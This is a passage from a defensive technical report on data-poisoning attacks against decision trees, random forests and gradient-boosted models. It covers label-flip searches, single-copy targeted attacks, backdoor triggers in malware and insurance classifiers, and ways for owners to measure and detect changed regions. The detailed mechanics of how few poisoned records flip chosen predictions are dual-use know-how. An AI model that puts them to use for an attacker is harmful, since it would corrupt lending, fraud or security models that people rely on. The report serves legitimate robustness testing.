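A tester can reduce this problem by breaking ties with the average probability the model gives to the correct class, which usually falls a little with each damaging flip before any prediction changes. The tester can also have the search consider groups of flips, such as just enough to reverse a leaf, and compare them by errors per flip. In the example above, the large leaf gives about 13 errors per flip and each small one gives five.

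### How Timber avoids growing whole trees

Calzavara and colleagues designed their attack, Timber, to run the same greedy search with less retraining. Timber first trains the model and then marks the stable records at each node, which are those whose labels can change without altering the node's best split.

Timber looks for records whose label flip would change the chosen split by comparing the best split with every rival. The effect of a flip on that comparison depends only on the record's label, its side of the best split and its side of the rival, so there are at most eight kinds of flip to check. The class counts needed are already available from training. If one kind of flip would put the rival ahead, Timber marks all records of that kind as unstable. It does the same if the flip would create a tie and the training algorithm would consider the rival first.

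To test a flip, Timber follows the record's path from the root to the first node where the record is unstable, and regrows only the subtree rooted at that node. If the record is stable at every split on its path, Timber retrains only the leaf. After trying every candidate, it keeps the most damaging flip, then trains and marks the model again for the next round.

The saving comes from avoiding work near the root. Splitting a node of $m$ records with $d$ features takes on the order of $d \, m \log m$ steps, so splitting a node with a tenth of the root's records takes less than a tenth as many steps as splitting the root.

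Timber gives the same result as plain greedy search. The flip cannot change any split outside the regrown sub-tree, so retraining the whole tree would produce an identical one, and each candidate would get the same accuracy. (In a forest, this requires retraining to repeat the same random choices of features. Both searches also have to break ties in the same way.)

For a forest, Timber regrows the affected sub-tree in each tree and measures the accuracy of the whole forest. It also gives each record a score that predicts the amount of retraining. The score is the share of the training set at the record's first unstable node, averaged over the trees. If every tree has its own processor thread, Calzavara and colleagues suggest using the largest share instead of the average, because the slowest tree determines the running time.

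The score matters most for a faster variant, Timber with early stopping (TES). In each round, TES tries the records with the lowest scores first and takes the first flip that lowers accuracy at all. If it examined 10% of the records per round on average, the earlier estimate of 2.5 million trees would fall to 250,000.

If no candidate lowers accuracy, Timber and TES both flip the label that raises it least. This can help the model in the short term, but it also changes the class counts, which may make a more damaging flip possible later.

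The shortcut fails for gradient boosting because each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, so a flip can change the best split at nodes the flipped record never reaches. The owner of a boosted model can still use greedy search by retraining the whole model for each candidate. To reduce the number of retrainings, the owner can limit each round to a few hundred candidates from a fast influence ranking, plus records that could reverse a nearly tied split.

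### Results on four datasets

Calzavara and colleagues tested the attacks on Musk2 (descriptions of molecules, labelled as musk or not), a wine dataset, Spambase and Breast Cancer. They trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. For each dataset, they chose the best forest on clean data, allowing 2 to 15 trees and no bootstrap sampling. They kept that forest's settings when they retrained on poisoned data. The attacker could flip labels only in the positive class, with budgets from 1% to 10% of the training set. The table shows the test results at 10%.

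| Dataset | Training records | Trees | F1, clean | F1, Timber | F1, TES | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, Timber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 5,278 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Wine | 5,198 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Spambase | 3,681 | 15 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Breast Cancer | 455 | 14 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

F1 fell much further than accuracy on three of the four datasets. The difference is largest on Musk2, where 85% of the molecules are not musk. A model that always predicted "not musk" would have an accuracy of 0.85, and the poisoned forest's accuracy of 0.88 is only 0.03 higher.

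The next table gives the running times for a 10% budget with 16 threads. GES is greedy search with early stopping, but without Timber's partial retraining or ordering of the records.

| Dataset | Greedy | Timber | GES | TES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 3 h 8 min | 29 min |
| Wine | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Spambase | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 1 h 12 min | 15 min |
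| Breast Cancer | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 55 s | 37 s |

Timber helped little on the wine data, where most flips disturb a split high in the tree. On Breast Cancer, marking the stable records took more time than it saved. These forests are also small. If running time grows in proportion to the number of trees, a 100-tree forest on Spambase would take Timber about 21 hours and TES about an hour and a half.

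Calzavara and colleagues also ran two attacks that need much less computation, because they choose all their flips in one round without using the model. One ranks records by a score based on entropy. The other divides the records into two clusters and chooses by distance. Both finished within seconds but did less damage than the greedy attacks. On Musk2, the entropy attack still reduced F1 to 0.49, so most of the fall in F1 on that dataset did not require a search.

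### How much of the damage came from choosing well

A budget of 10% of the training set is a much larger share of the positive class when all the flips have to come from that class. The size of that share affects how the results should be read, and so does the number of positives that the poisoned forest misses. The second figure follows from the published scores. If $e$ is the share of predictions that are wrong and $TP$ is the share that are correct positives, then

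$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + e}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad TP = \frac{F_1 \, e}{2(1 - F_1)}.$$

Dividing $TP$ by the share of the data that is positive gives the proportion of positives that the forest still classifies correctly. It labels the rest negative.

| Dataset | Positive share of the data | Positives flipped | Positives missed after Timber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 15% | 65% | about 75% |
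| Wine | 25% | 40% | about 61% |
| Spambase | 39% | 25% | about 44% |
| Breast Cancer | 63% | 16% | about 41% |

(For Breast Cancer, the clean scores are possible only if the positive class is the larger one.)

On Musk2, the attacker flipped nearly two-thirds of the positive labels. Flipping that many at random would leave a typical pure positive leaf with 35% positives, which is enough to reverse its prediction. So although Musk2 has the largest fall in F1, it is weak evidence that choosing the records mattered. Breast Cancer is stronger evidence, because flipping 16% of the positive labels at random would leave a pure positive leaf with 84% positives, yet the forest missed about two in five positives. Spambase also suggests that the choice mattered, though less strongly.

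Calzavara and colleagues ran a random baseline, which would have shown this directly, but left it out of the results because it performed poorly at these budgets. They do not give its figures or say whether the random flips came only from the positive class.

The closest available comparison comes from *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2022), which flipped random labels in two of the same datasets and averaged five runs. With 10% of labels flipped, an ordinary forest lost 3.4 points of accuracy on Musk2 and 3.2 on Spambase. Timber, also at 10%, lowered the forests' accuracy by about 8 and 13 points. Even flipping 30% of labels at random on Spambase lowered accuracy by only 10.8 points, less than Timber did at 10%.

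The comparison is rough because Anisetti and colleagues discarded records until the two classes were the same size, which left 1,628 training records for Musk2 instead of 5,278. They also flipped labels in both classes and used different forest software. The fourfold difference on Spambase is large enough that choosing which records to flip probably explains much of it, but the exact advantage of doing so is unknown.

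### Why small local changes sometimes did more

Timber's full search should usually do more damage than TES, which accepts the first harmful flip. It did on three of the datasets, but on Musk2 TES reduced F1 to 0.34 and Timber only to 0.39. This can happen because choosing the best flip in each round does not necessarily produce the best set of flips. The difference may also be due to the metric. Both attacks chose flips by accuracy, and both left the Musk2 forest with an accuracy of 0.88. TES did better only on F1, which neither attack used to select flips.

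The comparison between TES and GES is better evidence that local changes are effective. Both attacks accept the first harmful flip they find and differ mainly in the order in which they try records. TES lowered F1 further than GES on three datasets and by one point less on Spambase. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that prioritizing small sub-trees makes the losses from TES more consistent.

A flip in a small sub-tree may leave the damage from earlier rounds in place. A flip that changes a split near the root makes the algorithm regrow much of the tree, which can undo some of that damage. Nobody has tested this explanation on these attacks, and four datasets are too few to establish a general advantage. TES is also faster, so a tester can run it first, run Timber if time allows, and keep the result with the larger loss of accuracy.

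### How far the results apply to other models

Calzavara and colleagues report their final scores on the test set, but they don't say which data the search used to measure accuracy. If it used the test set, the scores describe the worst case for those records, and the same flips would probably reduce accuracy less on new inputs. This could matter a lot on Breast Cancer, where the test set has only 114 records and each one accounts for 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. The largest of nearly 300 measured losses in each round would be partly due to chance. This is the first thing to check when rerunning their published code. Paudice and colleagues avoid the problem by using one set of records for the search and another for the final result.

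The attacker in these experiments knows the training data, algorithm and settings, and the attack may even depend on the random choices of features in one forest. The model's owner can check for this dependence by retraining on the same poisoned data with several other random seeds. If the accuracy loss shrinks, part of the attack relied on knowing the original seed.

Keeping the forest's settings fixed may also make the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. An owner who retuned the model on the poisoned data might choose larger leaves or shallower trees, which could reduce the loss of accuracy, or increase it if the flips are concentrated. A test should retrain the model the same way the owner does.

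Other choices make the published results understate the worst case. An attacker who can flip labels in both classes has more sets to choose from, so the worst set is at least as bad. The experiments also do not cover attackers who can edit features or add records.

The results do not show how much accuracy larger forests with bootstrap sampling would lose, and such forests are more common than the ones in these experiments. An owner should test the forest they actually use instead of a smaller copy, even if that means using TES or a shortlist of candidates.

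Calzavara and colleagues presented Timber at an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning in 2025. In April 2026, their university's publication record showed no citations in Scopus, an index of academic papers. A short search found no later work that builds on the attack or disputes it, so for now the results come from a single group.

### What a test report should state

Many of the uncertainties above come from missing details, so a report on a worst-case accuracy test should state:

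- the size of the training set, the number of records in each class, and the budget as a share of the whole set and of each class the attacker may flip
- the number of trees, their maximum depth and minimum leaf size, whether they use bootstrap samples, and whether the owner tuned these settings again after the poisoning
- what the attacker knows, including the random seed
- the search method, the measure it used to choose flips, its rule for ties, any shortlist or early stopping, and how many models it trained
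- which records the search used to measure the loss, and which separate records gave the final result
- the loss at several budgets, both in overall accuracy and in the error rate for each class, next to the accuracy of always guessing the larger class
- the loss from the same number of random flips in the same classes, with the spread over repeated draws
- how much the loss varies when the owner retrains on the same poisoned data with different seeds

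## Testing whether chosen predictions can be changed

Changing a single prediction can take far fewer poisoned records than lowering a model's overall accuracy. For example, someone who wants a bank's model to approve their loan application needs to change only that prediction. The model's owner can test for this by picking a target input, poisoning the training data, retraining the model, and checking whether the target's prediction has changed.

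Researchers have tried two targeted poisoning attacks on tree models. One adds copies of the target input with the wrong label to the training data, which changes the prediction for that input. The other plants a trigger in the training data, which the attacker can later put into many different inputs.

### One copied record

In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested the copying attack on 30 public datasets with two classes and only numerical features. Most of the study concerns tabular foundation models, which read labelled rows at prediction time instead of training on them. It also covers three ordinary models: a random forest, the gradient-boosting library CatBoost, and logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight.

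The training sets had 432 to 2,400 rows. For each of 1,480 targets, Alparslan replaced one to five randomly chosen rows with exact copies of the target with the wrong label, then retrained the model. The copies never made up more than 1.2% of the training set. Each model's results include only the targets it classified correctly before the attack, which left 1,235 for the forest. The table gives the percentage of those predictions that changed, averaged over the datasets.

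| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.7 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| CatBoost | 52 | 80 | 93 | 99 |
| Logistic regression | 1.8 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Replacing a row also removes a genuine record, which might change a prediction by itself. As a control, Alparslan replaced the same rows with copies that had the correct label, and no correct prediction changed in any of the three models. The wrong label therefore caused the changes.

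### Why one copy is enough in a forest

The forest used scikit-learn's default settings, which nearly guarantee the result. It had 100 trees, each trained on a bootstrap sample and grown until its leaves were pure.

The target has the same feature values as the copy, so it reaches the same pure leaf. Every tree that drew the copy therefore votes for the wrong class, no matter how many genuine records nearby have the right label.

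A bootstrap sample includes any given record about 63.2% of the time. If every tree trained on the poisoned record votes for the wrong class, that class wins a majority in about 99.5% of forests of 100 trees, even if all the other trees vote correctly. Usually some of the other trees are wrong as well. If 5% of them are, the attack fails in only about 0.15% of forests.

The experimental results fit this calculation. Only 16 of the 1,235 targets kept their correct prediction after one copy was added, and all 16 had a genuine duplicate in the training set, meaning a record with the same feature values and the correct label.

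Adding trees does not help the owner. A larger forest averages out random variation, but here the average favours the wrong class, so more trees only make the wrong answer more certain. Smaller bootstrap samples would help a little. If each tree draws $sn$ records instead of $n$, the chance that it includes at least one of $b$ copies is about $1 - e^{-bs}$. For a single copy, this falls below one half when $s$ is below 0.69. At $s = 0.5$, one copy reaches 39% of the trees and would usually fail, but two copies reach 63%, so the attacker would only need to add a second copy. The smaller samples may also make the forest less accurate.

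### What a genuine duplicate changes

No split can separate two records with identical features. When a tree draws both the poisoned copy and a genuine duplicate, they end up in the same leaf, and the leaf's class shares depend on how often the tree drew each one. Suppose there are $b$ poisoned copies and $d$ genuine duplicates. A tree draws at least one of them with a probability of about $1 - e^{-(b+d)}$, and each draw is equally likely to be any of the $b + d$ records. If the trees that draw none of them are right, the forest's average probability for the wrong class is about

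$$\frac{b}{b+d}\left(1 - e^{-(b+d)}\right).$$

With one poisoned copy and one correctly labelled duplicate, the forest's expected probability for the attacker's label is 0.43. The two records cancel out on average, so the 14% of trees that drew neither tip the result toward the correct prediction. Allowing for chance variation in a forest of 100 trees, the correct prediction survives about 96% of the time. With two copies against one duplicate, the expected probability rises to 0.63, the same as for a single copy with no duplicate. To change the prediction reliably, the attacker needs more copies than there are duplicates.

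Alparslan's results follow this pattern. In a wine dataset where no target had more than two duplicates, three copies changed every prediction. In a banknote dataset where no target had more than three duplicates, four copies changed every prediction. In a mammography dataset, which included a target with 708 duplicates, five copies left the predictions for five targets unchanged.

Duplicates can't be relied on for protection, though, because only 17 of the 1,480 targets had any. Those 17 were in four of the 30 datasets. Duplicates are most likely in data with few features or coarse values. A record of a customer's exact income, age and account history may well be unique.

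### Larger leaves and other models

A minimum leaf size weakens the attack because the copy shares its leaf with genuine records. Suppose every leaf must hold at least five records, and all the genuine records near the target have the correct label. A tree that drew the copy then gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.2 instead of 1. Across the forest, the copy adds about 0.13, which changes the prediction only if the clean forest gave the wrong class more than about 0.37. If the clean forest gave the wrong class a probability near 0, the attacker needs about three copies for leaves of five records and 11 for leaves of 20. The attack therefore still needs few copies relative to a large training set, and the owner still faces the trade-off described earlier, where reversing a larger leaf changes more predictions at once.

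Alparslan did not vary the forest's leaf size, but the CatBoost results show how a model with larger leaves can behave. CatBoost trained 1,000 trees of depth six. Each tree has at most 64 leaves, so with a training set of 2,400 records, the leaves hold an average of at least 37 records each. The copy is rarely alone in a leaf, but each tree corrects a little of the earlier trees' error on it, and over 1,000 trees these corrections can add up to a changed prediction.

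The effect of adding copies depends heavily on the dataset. One copy changed 10% of the targeted predictions on an electricity price dataset and all of them on three other datasets. Two of those three had the fewest training rows, 432 and 455, so each copy was a larger share of the data.

Logistic regression resisted the attack because all the training records together determine its weights, so it cannot fit one point separately. One copied record changed the target's predicted probability by a median of only 0.003. This rigidity also limits accuracy on data with complicated patterns. On a scale where 1 means the model ranks every positive record above every negative one, logistic regression averaged 0.885 without an attack, and the forest averaged 0.922. The forest's ability to fit small regions of the data contributes to its accuracy but also lets one copied record change a prediction.

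### How far the copying results apply

The attacker has to know the target's feature values before the model is trained and get a copy of the target with the wrong label into the training data. Alparslan suggests that this is easiest for someone who both records cases with their outcomes and submits their own application. Such a person has more chances with a lender that retrains its model every week than with one that retrains every year.

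An exact copy is also easy to detect. Some data pipelines drop repeated records, and a check for training records that match an incoming input would find the copy. An attacker could alter the copy slightly to get past such checks. The altered copy would still work in every tree where no split separates it from the target, which is more likely if the changes are small or affect features the trees rarely use. Alparslan did not test altered copies, so the 98.7% applies only to exact ones.

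The study also doesn't report how many other predictions change in a forest. Alparslan reports the effect on other test rows only for the two foundation models, where the ranking score changed by 0.001 or less on average. A forest would probably behave similarly, because voting usually confines the effect of a single wrong label to a small area. An owner can check this during the same test.

### How a trigger makes its own region

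To plant a trigger, the attacker adds training records that share an unusual pattern of feature values and have the label the attacker wants. Trees are vulnerable to this because they can isolate a region that contains little genuine data. Suppose a node in a malware detector holds 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and only four of them, two of each kind, have a value above 90 for a certain feature. Splitting at 90 gives no gain, because both sides are half malicious. If an attacker adds 40 harmless files with values above 90, that side has 42 harmless files and two malicious ones, and the Gini gain rises from zero to 0.017. If the tree then makes the split, a malicious file that reaches this node with a value above 90 goes to a branch where 95% of the training files are harmless.

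The same 40 files would have much less effect in a crowded region. If 400 of the genuine files had values above 90, and 300 of those were malicious, the region would contain 300 malicious files and 140 harmless ones after the attack, so its label would stay malicious. The attacker would need to add more than 200 files to reverse it.

Few genuine inputs have the unusual values, so the new region barely affects accuracy on ordinary test data.

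A trigger can still fail for several reasons. A split with a gain of 0.017 would rarely be chosen at the root, where genuine splits usually have larger gains, so the tree may use it only further down, or a boosted model may use it in only some of its trees. An earlier split may then send a malicious file down another branch, so the file never reaches the trigger split. And if every leaf must hold at least 100 records, the tree cannot isolate a region of 44 records.

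### Malware detection in 2020

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) ran an early test on boosted trees in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. They used the gradient-boosting library LightGBM to train a model of 100 trees on a public dataset of Windows programs, with 600,000 labelled training records and 2,351 features. As in the malware example from NIST, the attacker could submit files but not choose their labels, so all the poisoned records were harmless, correctly labelled programs that contained the trigger.

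Poisoning 1% of the training set (6,000 records) with an eight-feature trigger reduced the model's accuracy on malware with the trigger from 100% to below 3%, counting only malware that the clean model had detected. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. Even with 0.25% poisoned, the strongest version of the attack made the model miss most of the malware with the trigger.

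These figures assume that the attacker can set any feature freely. Changing a real program without breaking it is harder, and Severi and colleagues' tool could reliably alter only 17 features. When the attacker was limited to those 17 and had no access to the model, the detector caught about 55% of the triggered malware. That is much better than 3%, but still a serious failure for a security product.

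The results show that the attack worked on boosted trees at the time, but they do not estimate how well it would work against current detectors. It is also not safe to assume that labels are correct, since research in 2026 found that corrupted label sources can poison malware detectors too.

### Two insurance models with opposite results

Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) tested triggers on two insurance tasks in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*. Their boosted models, also built with LightGBM, predicted the size of health-insurance claims from 12 features and detected fraudulent car-insurance claims from about 30. The training sets had 11,123 and 12,335 records.

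In the attack on the health model, adding one record with a low claim to the training data roughly halved the model's prediction for that same record. This is closer to the copying attack than to a trigger, because the test input was identical to the added record. To test the trigger, Kühlem and colleagues made 20 further records that kept the pattern (for example, a certain disease, city and job) but changed most of the other features. For all three patterns they tried, the median prediction for these records also dropped after a few additions. The model's overall error did not clearly change.

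The attack largely failed on the fraud model. In most cases, the attacker had to add at least 200 identical records before the model classified that record as legitimate. When the added records varied in the features outside the pattern, as they must to look natural, the boosted model did not learn any of the three patterns, even after 1,000 additions. The most successful pattern with identical records included a car brand that appeared only three times in the training set, which fits the explanation that triggers work best where genuine data are scarce.

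Halving a predicted amount counts as a success on the health model, while on the fraud model the prediction has to cross a threshold. The two models' settings also differed greatly, and simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter.

Suppose one added record has a large error, and the other records in its leaf have none. With learning rate $\eta$ and at least $m$ records per leaf, each tree can remove at most a share $\eta/m$ of the error, so $T$ trees can remove at most

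$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\eta}{m}\right)^T.$$

The health model had a learning rate of 0.225 and at least 27 records per leaf, and the fraud model had a learning rate of 0.039 and at least 170. Kühlem and colleagues list two different numbers of trees for each model: 129 and 469 for health, and 56 and 30 for fraud. Depending on which is right, the limit is 66% or 98% for the health model, and about 1% either way for the fraud model. One record could therefore change the health model's prediction substantially but had almost no effect on the fraud model. The formula is for models that predict numbers, so it is only a rough guide for the fraud classifier.

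Kühlem and colleagues suggest that class weights may also have made the fraud model harder to attack. To avoid missing fraud, they weighted each fraudulent record about 60 times as heavily as a legitimate one. The attacker's records were all labelled legitimate, so about 60 of them were needed to offset one fraudulent record in the same leaf. The weighting made false alarms more common, and only 12% of the claims that the model flagged were fraudulent. It would presumably have helped an attacker who wanted an honest claim flagged as fraud.

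Their tests of model complexity give some support to the leaf-size explanation. Reducing the maximum number of leaves per tree in the health model from 41 to 10 made it more robust. Raising the maximum in the fraud model from 52 to 150 made no notable difference. This is not surprising, because each tree trained on a random 36% of the data and needed at least 170 records in every leaf, so it could have at most about 32 leaves under either maximum. The fraud model became far less robust when they allowed 500 leaves, reduced the minimum leaf size to 20 and added trees. They changed these settings together, so the test cannot show how much of the effect came from leaf size.

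### XGBoost in 2025

Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, obtained more uniform results with XGBoost, another gradient-boosting library. They poisoned 1% of the training records in five datasets, which covered income, bank marketing, forest cover, card fraud and particle physics. The poisoned models gave the attacker's label to between about 94% and 100% of inputs with the trigger, and their accuracy on ordinary inputs was almost unchanged. They designed the trigger on a neural network, so the attacker did not need to know that the victim would use XGBoost.

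They also compared their trigger with two earlier ones, with 2% of the records poisoned. On XGBoost, a simple trigger made of random but valid feature values succeeded slightly more often than theirs on the income data (99.98% against 99.51%) and the bank data (99.73% against 97.27%). The other earlier trigger succeeded 99.31% of the time on the bank data but only 18.61% on the income data. All three succeeded almost 100% of the time on the remaining datasets. A simple trigger can therefore be enough to attack a boosted tree model, but the choice of trigger can still decide whether the attack works, so an owner who sees one trigger fail cannot conclude that others would fail too.

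Before relying on success rates like these, an owner needs to check how common the attacker's label already is. In the card-fraud data, 99.8% of transactions are legitimate, so a 99.87% success rate at making the model answer "legitimate" could mean almost nothing if the test inputs include legitimate transactions. The 99.93% success rate for the rare label, "fraud", is much stronger evidence that the attack works.

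The other check is whether the trigger would change the prediction without any poisoning. A trigger alters the input's features, and some alterations would make a clean model predict the attacker's label too. This is more likely with the trigger Tajalli and colleagues designed, because they searched for a change that pushed a clean neural network towards that label. Giving the same triggered inputs to a clean copy of the XGBoost model separates the effect of poisoning from the effect of altering the input.

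### Why an average over random targets misleads

Published tests usually choose targets at random and report the average success rate, which can hide large differences between attacks. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 900 attacks on a neural network that classifies images, pairing each of 100 pictures of planes with nine wrong labels. They poisoned 1% of the training data and ran each attack eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks had a rate close to that: 58.67% succeeded in every trial, while 17.44% succeeded in less than 40% of their trials.

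An attack's average success across targets can mislead both people judging the attack and people protecting a model. To judge how powerful an attack is, Xu and colleagues recommend reporting its success on the hardest targets. An owner who wants to know how exposed a model is should look at the easiest targets, because an attacker who is free to choose will pick those. For example, if a lender's model is safe for 95% of applicants, a fraud ring needs to find only a few of the other 5%.

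Xu and colleagues also tried to identify easy targets in advance. They trained the network 100 times and measured how often it classified each image correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the plane images it had most consistently got right, and 93.83% of the time on those it had most often got wrong. The trained network's final confidence did not separate the two groups. In one comparison, it averaged 0.9985 for hard targets and 0.9999 for easier ones. Confidence is therefore an unreliable guide to how easy a target is to attack, as it was to the influence of a training record.

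The training-history measure failed on a second image dataset with 200 classes, where the images that the network most often got wrong were sometimes the hardest to attack. Its usefulness also depended on the budget, because too large a budget makes every target look equally exposed. For pictures of dogs, a budget of 1% gave attack success rates of 96% for the hard group and 99% for the easy one, while a budget of 0.1% gave 26% and 66%.

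None of these experiments used trees, which are not trained with the repeated passes over the data that the measure requires. In a forest with default settings, one copy changes the prediction for nearly every target that lacks a duplicate, so there is little to predict. For forests with larger leaves, the owner can estimate how many label flips each target would take by adding up Geertsema and Lu's weights for the records with the correct label, largest first, until the total closes the gap to 0.5.

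For example, if every leaf holds at least 20 records and the forest does not use bootstrap samples, no weight can exceed 0.05. By this estimate, a target to which the clean forest gives a 0.12 chance of the wrong class needs at least eight flips, while one at 0.46 might need only one. The estimate can be too high, because a flip that replaces a split may change the prediction by more than its weight. It is useful for choosing targets to test, but it does not prove that a target is safe. Proofs based on votes come later in the report.

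### What an owner should measure

The owner first needs a set of targets. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the average but can miss rare weaknesses. If none of 100 random targets changes, up to about 3% of all inputs could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. If 1% of inputs are vulnerable, the owner needs 299 random targets for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The owner should therefore add targets that seem easy to change, such as those with a small gap to 0.5 or with predictions that vary between retrained models. The set should also include inputs for which a wrong answer would be especially harmful, or especially profitable for someone.

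For each target, the owner can add wrongly labelled copies one at a time, retrain after each addition, and record the smallest number that changes the prediction. The distribution of these numbers is more informative than the average success rate for a fixed number of copies. Each retraining has to use the owner's full data pipeline, since a step that removes duplicates would block exact copies. Repeating the test with slightly altered copies shows whether that step is the only protection.

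A trigger test starts with the features that an outsider could realistically control. The owner can count how many genuine training records share each pattern of those features, then test the rare patterns first. The poisoning budgets should start well below 1% of the training data.

| | Copied record | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The same copies with the correct label, replacing the same records | A clean model, given the same triggered inputs |
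| Inputs to count | Targets that the clean model classifies correctly | Inputs that do not already belong to the attacker's class |
| Main result | Smallest number of copies that changes each target | Share of inputs that get the attacker's label at each budget |
| Effect on other inputs | Share of other test predictions that change | Accuracy and error rate per class on inputs without the trigger |

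As in the accuracy tests, each result should come from several random seeds. The owner should report the average success rate, the rate for each class, and the rate for the easiest tenth of the targets. With copied records, it also helps to note which other inputs got a different prediction and whether they lie in the target's decision region. If many do, the attack has changed the prediction for a group of similar cases, such as every applicant in the same income and age range.

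## Finding the changed regions and repairing the data

A model owner who suspects an attack has the trained model and its training data but does not know which records the attacker altered. The owner has to find which predictions changed, decide whether ordinary retraining could explain the changes, and then correct or remove the records responsible.

### Why overall accuracy misses the damage

If a class or decision region makes up 3% of the inputs, errors there can lower a model's overall accuracy by at most three percentage points, even if every prediction in it becomes wrong. Suppose a test set has 2,000 records, 60 of them in one region. The clean model gets 160 records wrong, including two in that region. If an attack reverses the region's label, the model gets 58 of the 60 wrong. The error there rises from 3% to 97%, but overall accuracy falls only from 92.0% to 89.2%. With a test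 set of 500 records, even that drop could be missed, because an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A new batch of data may also improve predictions elsewhere and cancel the loss.

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, demonstrated the problem on a neural network that recognises vehicles by sound. Trucks made up about 3% of the recordings. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars (0.5% of the dataset, but about a quarter of the trucks in the training set), the network classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, yet overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. If the clean network had recognised trucks reliably, accuracy would have fallen by about 2.6 points, so it had probably misclassified many trucks already. Errors confined to a class that makes up 3% of the data can lower overall accuracy by at most three points, in trees as well as in networks.

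Checking the error rate of each class would have exposed this attack, but not a reversed region inside a large class or a trigger that no test record contains.

### Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

If the owner kept an earlier copy of the labels, comparing it with the current labels finds every later flip without any statistics. Dahme recommends storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each record and its label, so that any later edit shows up before training. Neither method helps if the labels were already wrong when they arrived.

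Otherwise the owner needs a reference model, trained with the same settings on records they have good reason to trust, such as those collected before a suspicious batch. For a single tree, the comparison has four parts:

1. Send the same inputs through both trees and note the first node on each path where the splits differ.
2. Count the share of inputs whose predicted label changes.
3. Send the suspect training records through the reference tree, and compare the label counts in each leaf with those of the trusted records.
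4. Compare the two models' error rates in each class and in each leaf of the reference tree, using test records with trusted labels.

The first differing node shows where a change began, but not how much it affects predictions. In the 11-record example, flipping record 5 changed the root split and therefore every path, but it changed the prediction at only one of the 11 feature values.

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) calls the share of changed predictions churn:

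$$C(h_A, h_B) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \mathbb{1}[h_A(x_i) \ne h_B(x_i)].$$

Two models with accuracies of 90% and 91% can have a churn as low as 1%, if the better model corrects some of the other's errors and adds none. If they make entirely different errors, churn can reach 19%. A one-point change in accuracy can therefore accompany a large change in individual predictions.

Comparing labels within leaves shows which records to inspect. If a reference leaf is 97% negative among trusted records and 40% negative among new ones, someone should check the new records in that leaf by hand. A real change in the population can produce the same pattern, so the difference alone doesn't prove that the records were poisoned.

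For a forest, the owner can measure churn and error on the combined prediction and divide the inputs into regions with one modest-sized tree trained on trusted data. Matching individual trees between two forests makes sense only if their training datasets have the same records in the same order, because otherwise the matched trees have different bootstrap samples.

Test records can miss a trigger because few genuine inputs fall in its region. Turney, in *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, recommends comparing trees on artificial inputs whose feature values are drawn evenly across their ranges, which breaks up the usual correlations between features. Two trees that split on different but closely correlated features can agree on nearly every real record but disagree on many artificial ones. With 10,000 artificial inputs, the standard deviation of the measured agreement is at most half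 a percentage point.

A small trigger region is still easy to miss. If it covers a tenth of the range of each of three features, only about 10 of the 10,000 inputs will fall in it. If both models are single trees, the owner can avoid sampling by listing every overlap between a leaf of one and a leaf of the other, and checking where the two leaves have different labels.

### How much trees change without an attacker

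Retraining on clean data can change a tree a great deal. According to *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a small change in the training sample can produce a tree with a drastically different structure, though it often performs equally well if the sample is large. In *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026), the features that ordinary trees split on varied substantially between training folds. Trees built to represent a whole forest used nearly the same features each time, but their predictions were about as stable as those of ordinary trees.

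A structural measure can therefore raise an alarm when little has happened to the predictions. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* offers one of the more careful measures. It describes each path by the edges of its box and its label, and defines the distance between paths $p$ and $q$, for numerical features, as

$$d(p,q) = \sum_j \frac{|u_j^p - u_j^q| + |l_j^p - l_j^q|}{2(u_j - l_j)} + \lambda\, \mathbb{1}[k^p \ne k^q].$$

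Here $u_j^p$ and $l_j^p$ are the upper and lower edges of the box on feature $j$, $u_j - l_j$ is the feature's full range, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for different labels $k$. The method pairs the paths of two trees to minimize the total distance, including a penalty for unpaired paths. It then divides this total by an upper bound, $2^D(2D + \lambda)$ for trees of maximum depth $D$.

In a study of cancer patients, doubling the training data reduced a standard tree from depth four with five features to depth two with two features. The distance between the two trees was 11.21%. With $\lambda = 2D$, which weights labels and box edges equally, reversing the label of one leaf in a depth-four tree gives a distance of 3.1%. Ordinary retraining therefore moved this tree more than three times as far as an attack on one leaf would.

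Predictions can also be unstable. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 random forests on bootstrap resamples of COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether offenders will reoffend. For each test record, they estimated the probability that two of the forests would agree. It was below 0.7 for about half the records and about 0.5 for nearly a quarter. Two forests therefore disagreed, on average, on roughly a fifth of the records or more. On an income dataset, the probability of agreement was above 0.9 for most records, so an owner can't reuse a threshold from another dataset.

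### Setting the threshold

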